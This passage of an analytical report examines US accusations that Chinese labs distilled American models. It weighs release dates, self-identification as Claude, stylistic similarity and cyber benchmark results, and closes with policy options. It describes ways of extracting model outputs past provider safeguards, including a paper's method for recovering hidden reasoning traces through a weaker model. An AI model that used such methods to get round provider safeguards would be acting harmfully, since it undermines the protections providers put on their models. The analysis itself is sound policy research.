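If "V3" covers everything up to V3.2, every model in the table could have contributed to some version of it. But DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025, so Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 can't have contributed to any version of R1.

The agencies' time period also fits poorly with the models' release dates. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, which is late for "mid-2025". Either DeepSeek's campaign lasted longer than the agencies say, or the agencies mixed up records from different periods. They also don't explain which American model contributed to which version of V3 or R1.

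This matters because the agencies use the allegation to dispute the cost of the original V3. Given the dates, the only models whose answers DeepSeek could have used for V3 were GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. A campaign that began in late 2024 would have come too late for much of V3's pre-training, which took about 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. But the campaign could have supplied data for fine-tuning, which together with reinforcement learning took about two and a half hours on the same chips.

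The list is even less useful for explaining the original R1, whose main advance was long reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-4o can solve a problem step by step, but neither was trained to write the long, self-correcting reasoning traces that made R1 famous. The obvious model to copy would have been o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September 2024, but the agencies don't list it. DeepSeek may have used o1 anyway, but the advisory contains no evidence that it did.

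### The lists for the other companies

The dates make copying possible in most of the other pairings. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 14 months before Kimi K2 came out. They also say Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. GPT-5.5 was available in April, at least six weeks before Z.AI released GLM-5.2.

The allegation about MiniMax has the same weakness as the one about DeepSeek. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model. MiniMax released M2 in late October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the allegation can only be true of a later update, such as M2.1.

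Moonshot's list has several oddities. It names the same Google model twice, as Nano Banana and as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It includes GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than a year before the alleged campaign began. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so using its answers is hardly "malicious" distillation.

These mistakes don't mean that the agencies invented the campaigns. They may have copied model names from account logs or seized software settings without checking the dates. But the lists are less precise than they look, and they can't show that a particular American model helped train a particular Chinese one.

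### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The most disputed pairing is Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3, Michael Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. In September the agencies repeated the accusation, writing that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but they gave no figure for the amount.

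China rejected Kratsios's claim and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded by joking on X that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Shen (2026) quoted the post in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, along with AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

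Xian's first date is wrong. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and the company disabled the model for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The 1 July date is when Fable 5 returned (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Moonshot released K3 on 16 July (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

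Fable first came out 37 days before K3, but customers could use Fable on only about 18 of those days: three in June and 15 in July.

That is far too late for pre-training. K3's training data ends in early 2026, according to thezvi. The amount of compute needed also suggests it was too late. If K3's pre-training took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20,000 chips working as fast as those that trained V3 would have needed about 37 days for that stage alone.

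Fine-tuning could fit into the time available. natolambert writes that fine-tuning sets usually contain about a million prompts. Anthropic's count for Moonshot from May to July averages 250,000 exchanges a day, so 18 days at that rate would yield 4.5 million. Collection could have started right away, since MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release. With 1,000 chips, one training pass over a million examples of 5,000 tokens each would take about two and a half hours.

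The further data work and long reinforcement learning that follow would have been difficult to fit into the time available. Moonshot would have had to do all of it between early July and 16 July, or within five weeks if it had collected enough data in the three days in June. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for K3 or GLM-5.2.

Moonshot could still have added a small set of Fable's answers near the end of training, or used Fable to choose among K3's own attempts. Either would make the agencies' claim true, since they say that Moonshot took the data to train K3, not that the data improved it much. Some of this "Fable data" might also have come from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says answers in Fable's place when Fable's safeguards detect a distillation attempt.

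thezvi disagrees with Lambert. The blogger thinks that K3 learned from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", though Claude is "nothing close to the whole story". But the similarities that thezvi cites would also appear if Moonshot had used earlier Claude models, and the post doesn't explain how Fable's answers could have reached K3 in time. Lambert's argument is stronger because it follows the order in which labs train their models.

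The blogger also quotes researcher Gavin Leech's rough breakdown of K3's unexpectedly large benchmark gains. Leech attributes 15% of them to distillation from Claude, with 3% from imitating its outputs and 12% from using frontier models to grade or select Moonshot's own data. These are guesses with no stated method.

China's commerce ministry has a good point about the short interval between the releases of Fable and K3, but Moonshot could still have used older American models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, five months before K3, and GPT-5, which the agencies also list among Moonshot's targets, came out 11 months before K3. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

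The dates also fit copying from Fable much better for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for K3. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further training, 16 weeks after Fable's return. That would have left enough time for both fine-tuning on Fable's answers and reinforcement learning. Lambert likewise says that Fable could help future models.

### Models that identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT

When asked what it is, K3 sometimes answers that it is Claude. The only published rate comes from a user called typebulb, whom thezvi quotes as finding that it happens "1 in 10 times". The user didn't give the wording of the question or the number of attempts. Two such answers in 20 attempts would be consistent with a true rate from 1% to 32%, and ten in 100 with a rate from 5% to 18%.

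Distillation is a natural explanation for why Chinese models call themselves Claude. If some of the example answers used in fine-tuning mention Claude, the model becomes more likely to give that name when asked what it is. Lambert thinks this is the cause, and that it probably happens because labs train on Claude's reasoning as well as its final answers.

But a model can also pick up a rival's name from the public web, where people have posted many conversations with chatbots. When the original DeepSeek-V3 came out, it often identified itself as ChatGPT, whose answers were already common online. American models make the same mistake. In December 2023, Google's Gemini sometimes identified itself as a Baidu chatbot when asked in Chinese, and nobody seriously suggests that Google built Gemini by copying Baidu.

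The web explanation is less convincing for K3 than for V3. ChatGPT has had far more users than Claude, so a model that got its identity from web pages would be more likely to call itself ChatGPT. K3's use of the name Claude therefore suggests that it was trained on Claude's outputs, but doesn't show whether they made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data or a thousandth.

Another possible reason is that Moonshot was forwarding customers' requests to Claude, as has been alleged. typebulb made the remark before Moonshot released K3's weights, when people could use the model only through Moonshot's servers. If Moonshot was forwarding requests then, some of the answers identifying the model as Claude may really have come from Claude. Anyone can rule this out by repeating the test on a downloaded copy of K3.

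If a model never calls itself Claude, that doesn't rule out copying either. A lab can search its training data for "Claude" and "Anthropic" and delete or replace the names before training. The test is therefore more likely to detect copying by labs that skip this step.

### Similarities in style and reasoning

Comparing whole texts avoids some of these problems, because a lab can't remove a writing style as easily as a name. typebulb also measured the cross-entropy between K3's answers and those of many other models. In this method, a program uses one model's writing to estimate the probability p of each word or phrase, then averages −log p over another model's writing. A low average means the two models write alike.

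typebulb called K3's similarity to Claude "very suspicious" and published the code, but relied on Claude Fable for help with the statistics. thezvi reports no error rate for the comparison. To interpret the result, one would need to know how often two models that have never trained on each other's outputs come out equally close.

Better-known work on DeepSeek shows why a low error rate can still mislead. In March 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that 74.2% of texts by DeepSeek-R1 matched the style of OpenAI's models. It had trained three programs to recognise text by four families of models, and counted a match only when all three agreed. It reported a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

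That rate measures how often the programs confuse the four families they were trained on, not how often a new model picks up an OpenAI-like style from the web, which is the alternative explanation for R1. The programs also found no match for 99.3% of texts by Microsoft's Phi-4, although Microsoft had trained it partly on synthetic data from GPT-4 models. A stylistic match, or the lack of one, is therefore weak evidence about whether a lab copied another's model.

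A student model, trained on a teacher model's output, can pick up more than the teacher's style. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers with no visible connection to owls. After they fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. But the effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same or a closely related model. Claude and Kimi have different starting models, so K3 would have to pick up Claude's traits from the content of the text.

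Jan Betley, one of the researchers in that experiment, looked for such a trait in K3. Claude gives a lower probability that the AI bubble will burst when the question concerns an investment in Anthropic, and Betley reports in thezvi's post that K3 does the same. K3 is unlikely to have picked up such a specific bias from ordinary web pages. But a model that has learned to call itself Claude may favour Anthropic for that reason alone, so the bias may not be separate evidence of copying.

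K3's reasoning traces may be more revealing. One user noticed that they follow the same pattern as Claude's, for example by ending with decisions about how to format the answer. Anthropic mostly hides Claude's full reasoning, so the public web should contain much less of it than of Claude's finished answers. But this is only one person's impression, and K3 could have learned some of the same habits from the reasoning summaries that Anthropic publishes.

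"Stolen Thoughts", a paper by eight researchers, showed that outsiders can recover hidden reasoning by taking it in encrypted form from a provider and sending it to a weaker, less protected model. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, the paper suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain such reasoning, and it also implicated Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The paper makes the accusation about hidden reasoning more believable, but it doesn't prove that either company used this method.

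### Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks

K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than its general scores suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested it on 41 known flaws in a web browser. K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models. It did not reach the most serious level of attack on any of the 41 tasks, while the American models reached it on 20. Allowing for chance, K3's true success rate at that level is probably below about 9%.

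The institutes also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 completed an average of 17 steps and GLM-5.2 completed 11, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest American model finished it in six or seven.

The Decoder argues that distillation may explain this. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little on attacks. A model trained on those answers would become good at programming but stay weak at cyberattacks. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable's safeguards prevented it from making any progress on such tasks. The institutes tested the American models with these safeguards switched off, so they measured an ability that no ordinary customer could have copied.

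The dates weaken the argument because Fable 5 probably came too late to contribute much to K3's training. The safeguards that matter are therefore those on earlier Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 was available for five months before K3, and Anthropic says it had no safeguards that block cyber requests. If Moonshot relied on that model, it could have collected examples of cyber work as well.

K3 also did well in biology, another area Fable's safeguards cover. On GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, it beat GPT-5.5 and the Claude Opus model tested, thezvi reports, and no earlier open model had come close. Fable refused most requests on that test, so K3 should have done badly if blocked requests left gaps in its abilities.

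Z.AI's GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the pattern either. CAISI (2026) rated its general ability as similar to GPT-5.2's (December 2025) and its cyber ability as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's (February 2026). By that measure GLM-5.2 is slightly better at cyber tasks than at other tasks, although the agencies accuse Z.AI too of distilling American models. Its poor result on the browser test shows how much the answer depends on which tasks are chosen.

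K3 may simply be worse at long, difficult work. It does much better on easier cyber tests, getting nearly full marks on an older benchmark and performing about level with GPT-5.5 on a private one. As with long office tasks, small differences in each step also compound. If all 32 steps had to succeed, a model with a 93% success rate per step would complete about one attack in ten, and a model with a 98.7% rate would complete about two in three.

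Moonshot may also have given cyber tasks little attention when it trained K3, either to make the model safer to release or because its customers mostly want help with ordinary software. One user quoted by thezvi believes that Z.AI left cyber tasks out of GLM-5.2's training data, and that the model has only the skill that carries over from general programming. If Moonshot did the same, K3 would be weak at cyber tasks whether it was trained heavily on Claude's answers or not at all.

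## What would happen if Chinese labs lost access to American models?

Losing access to American models would probably set Chinese labs back by a few months, and losing foreign chips could set them back further. Nobody has yet cut off either completely. In November 2026 the US government tightened its chip rules just as American labs were making their models harder to copy, so the slowdown that people close to the Chinese labs now describe has at least two causes.

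### What each explanation predicts

If Chinese progress depends mainly on American models' answers, it should slow soon after the labs lose access. If it depends mainly on the labs' own engineering and training, its pace should barely change. If compute matters most, the gap should depend mainly on the supply of chips, whether or not the labs keep access.

Even if Chinese labs progress mainly by copying, losing access to American models would take time to slow them visibly. A lab can keep training on answers it has already saved. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is much of the appeal for developers short of compute, because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A lag measured in months also can't grow by more than one month per month, even if Chinese labs release nothing, so a complete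 cut-off in September could have added at most three months by December.

By the earlier estimates, OpenAI's compute has doubled about every six months, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every T months, where T is between six and 12. If losing access to American models cut a Chinese lab's effective compute by a factor of k, its lag could eventually grow by roughly log₂(k) ÷ (1/6 + 1/T) months.

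| What the lab loses | Fall in effective compute | Extra lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| American answers, if they help only slightly | 1.25-fold | 1 to 1.3 |
| American answers, if they help a great deal | 4-fold | 6 to 8 |
| Half of its chips | 2-fold | 3 to 4 |

The fourfold case is one reading of the "several-fold" saving that Epoch AI guesses distillation can bring. The table's figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast because they don't allow for any substitute the lab might find. But a lab without a teacher model has to generate more training data on its own chips, so losing access to models and chips at once could hurt more than the separate figures suggest.

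### What forecasters expect

Kevin Xu, who writes the blog Interconnected and has visited most of the leading Chinese labs, expects that losing access to American models would set Chinese labs back temporarily. He thinks labs distil because they are short of good data. Independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would therefore suffer most, because labs inside large companies can use data from their parents' other businesses, such as ByteDance's videos or Xiaomi's devices.

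Later accusations weaken that distinction. When Xu wrote, Anthropic had publicly named only independent labs. By September it had attributed more exchanges to Alibaba than to all the other companies combined, and some to Xiaomi. If Anthropic is right, labs with rich parent companies also wanted answers from American models, though they may find those answers easier to replace.

Millidge expects little harm, because most of the later progress comes from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, and Chinese experts could write the starting examples. Xu agrees that labs could replace the data, but he found no Chinese equivalent of Scale, Surge or Mercor. One team told him it had tried Chinese data vendors and got poor work. He thinks a Chinese data industry would grow quickly if labs were willing to pay for it, since it is far easier to build than advanced chipmaking machines. A delay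 of some months is more likely on Xu's account than on Millidge's, because somebody would first have to recruit the experts and learn to check their work.

Epoch AI thinks access matters more. It warned in April that American labs could keep their strongest models private or offer them only to selected customers, which would make it hard for labs with little compute to keep up through distillation. It also expects leading labs to gain more from using their best models in their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the ratio of compute between labs stayed the same.

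A US official went further than any of these forecasters, telling Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither side gave a figure for its contribution.

Others think compute matters more. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint. Executives have some reason to say this, since it supports the case for looser export controls and makes their engineers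 look good. But Moonshot also gave up revenue for lack of chips when it suspended new subscriptions in July, according to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP.

### The delays of November 2026

Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would push its next flagship, Kimi K4, to around mid-2027.

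The new American chip rule, which took effect on 19 November, closes a route that let Chinese labs use Nvidia chips without importing them. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), anyone supplying American chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if that centre provides Chinese companies with more compute than about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At the speed of the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3, 750 H100s would take about 2.7 years to supply the compute estimated for Kimi K3's pre-training. Renting a few chips in each of many places would be a poor substitute, because the chips in a pre-training run constantly exchange results.

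The timing helps separate the effects of distillation safeguards and the chip rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why a Z.AI model due that month was still in training. One insider attributed part of that delay to better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, a delay of a month or two. The same person said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's extra six months depend only on compute.

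These reports therefore attribute more of the delay to chips than to safeguards, but the comparison is between a complete loss of foreign compute and a partial loss of answers from American models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work but did not say by how much. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind Z.AI's latest release, and a project that large can run late for reasons unrelated to chips or safeguards.

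Tencent, which the US agencies did not accuse of distillation, said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames American chip controls for the industry's delays. Tencent's delay suggests that the cause is a shortage affecting every lab rather than the distillation crackdown, though Tencent may have used American models' answers without being accused of it.

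*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag behind American models at up to nine months and attributes it jointly to export controls, still-maturing Chinese chip technology and the distillation crackdown. Nine months would be only one month more than CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, but a clear setback for Moonshot, whose recent models have trailed by less.

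### Did earlier restrictions slow Chinese labs?

American providers have restricted access before, with mixed results. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from the start, yet DeepSeek released a competitive reasoning model about four months after o1's preview. This is some evidence that Chinese labs could develop reasoning models without detailed examples from American ones. But outsiders have since found ways to recover hidden traces, so hiding them made copying harder but did not prevent it.

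Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 could provide another test of whether Chinese labs depend on copying. If they do, they should take longer to match a restricted model than one that anyone can buy. The delay should be clearest in cyber skills, because worries about cyberattacks motivated many of the restrictions. In June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* that Z.AI was narrowing the gap in cybersecurity even as Washington tightened its oversight. But a later government test found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 far behind on a long simulated attack. Chinese labs could also still query other strong American models throughout this period, so they always had one to learn from.

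Anthropic's counts suggest that the tighter account checks after its February report did not cut Chinese labs off from its models. Its September count of exchanges was more than ten times its February count, and most of the exchanges dated from May to July. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 came out while the alleged copying was still going on, and perhaps growing, so they are not evidence that Chinese labs do well without American models' answers.

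Models released since September are a better test, but there are few. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro first passed exactly six months before K3.1 Pro's release. A LessWrong user pointed this out in a discussion on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026). K3 had trailed by 4.4 to 5.3 months in July, so the lag may have grown by about a month, which is within the index's uncertainty. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, possibly on answers it had collected before the safeguards improved.

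Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November while GLM-5.5 was delayed. GLM-5.4 is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. This claim has not yet been independently confirmed. If it is, it would be good evidence for the efficiency explanation, because the gain came when both chips and answers from American models were becoming harder to get.

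The next year should provide clearer evidence. Moonshot relies on rented chips abroad, while Z.AI has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, according to Constantin. Both labs face the same safeguards, so if Moonshot falls behind Z.AI, chips would be the likelier reason. If both fall behind ByteDance and other labs with plenty of their own data, losing access to American models' answers would be a better explanation.

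### Chinese labs that the agencies did not accuse

The labs accused of distillation did not lead the other Chinese labs on Arena in the spring of 2026, when ByteDance and then Baidu had the top Chinese model. If distillation were the core of Chinese progress, the accused labs should have been well ahead. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Meituan. Xiaomi's MiMo models reached nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of their launch.

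But the agencies' list doesn't separate labs that copied from labs that didn't. Anthropic accuses Xiaomi too. In February 2026, researchers from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model on those plans. Reuters found many such cases in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one case, from November 2024, researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train a large Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

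These papers show that the practice had spread well beyond six companies, though they involve modest amounts of data and don't show that Meituan used American answers in LongCat-2.0. The unaccused labs ByteDance and Tencent also have large businesses that supply money and data, so their success doesn't show how Moonshot or DeepSeek would manage without American models.

### American developers that learn from Chinese models

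Nearly all the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been Chinese, even though American developers can buy the best chips. This fits the copying explanation, since Chinese labs allegedly train on the outputs of American models in breach of their terms of use, and American developers who did the same would be easier for OpenAI or Anthropic to sue. A simpler explanation is that the strongest American labs mostly keep their best models closed, so a comparison of open-weight models leaves them out. Epoch AI reported in April that Meta, once the leading American supporter of open models, was moving towards closed releases.

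Thinking Machines, an American company with ready access to chips and talent, also found another lab's answers useful and used Kimi K2.5 to help train Inkling. Chinese labs that have lost access to Claude could use Kimi K2.5 as a teacher too. Lambert has observed that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which also suggests that these labs could find a good substitute for Claude.

However, K2.5 may itself have learned from American models. The US agencies say Moonshot trained the earlier K2 on data from GPT-4o, among other models. If so, some of what Inkling learned came from OpenAI through Moonshot's models, and Inkling doesn't show how well a lab can do without American models' answers. A cut-off now also could not undo earlier copying, because anyone can download the open-weight models and use them to produce more training data. These models would remain useful for teaching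 skills that Chinese models already have, but would help little with new skills that only American models have.

### What each explanation implies for policy

If Chinese labs narrowed the gap mainly by copying, the most effective policy would be to control access to American models. Providers would check customers more strictly, share information about suspicious accounts, hide their models' reasoning, and perhaps release their strongest models to fewer people. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly matters a lot and is comparatively easy to stop. They also list other ways Chinese labs benefit from America, including smuggled chips, espionage, and training environments that the labs buy. If Chinese labs lost access completely, their engineers would also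 no longer be able to use Claude or GPT to help write code.

If compute matters most, chip controls would slow Chinese labs more than cutting off their access to American models. The Hudson Institute calls compute China's main chokepoint, but warns that policy and enforcement have not kept pace. Labs can also partly make up for a lack of chips by training on American models' answers, so the two kinds of control support each other. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats distillation as a way round China's shortage of compute. Anthropic similarly argues that Chinese labs have world-class talent and stay close to American labs through export-control loopholes and distillation. In July it urged tighter export controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Anthropic would benefit commercially from both kinds of control.

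If Chinese engineering is the main reason the gap narrowed, neither kind of control would restore a large lead, and American labs would gain more from adopting and improving on published Chinese methods. Tighter chip controls could even strengthen Chinese suppliers in the long run. Experts told AFP that the restrictions are reducing access to chips for now but also give Beijing more reason to speed up development of its own (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

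By December 2026 the US government and American companies had acted on both access and chips.

| Measure | Date | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo on distillation | April 2026 | Access |
| Joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against distillation | By May 2026 | Access |
| Bills in the House and the Senate | In progress in May 2026 | Access |
| Threat of sanctions by Treasury Secretary Bessent | July 2026 | Access |
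| Joint advisory | September 2026 | Access |
| Licences for large-scale Chinese use of chips abroad | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chips |
| Curbs on chipmaking equipment and memory chips | Reportedly under consideration in November 2026 | Chips |

Fudan University described the companies' joint effort and the two bills in May. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November that the government and the American labs were clamping down at the same time. The chip rule already seems to be affecting the market. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

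Diplomacy has achieved less. US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Xu argues, unusually, that allowing some distillation could keep a competitor behind, because a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. But he adds that people still build the models, and capable people can end up ahead of the teacher. His premise about student models is also too strong, as Claude Sonnet's lead over the larger Opus showed.

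Support for American open-weight models would give companies and researchers an alternative to Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, and reduce American developers' need for Chinese models as teachers. Bessent said in July that the Trump administration still supported open models. But Chinese labs could also download those models and use them as teachers, without fake accounts or resellers. A ban on access to Claude and GPT would therefore achieve less as American open models improved.
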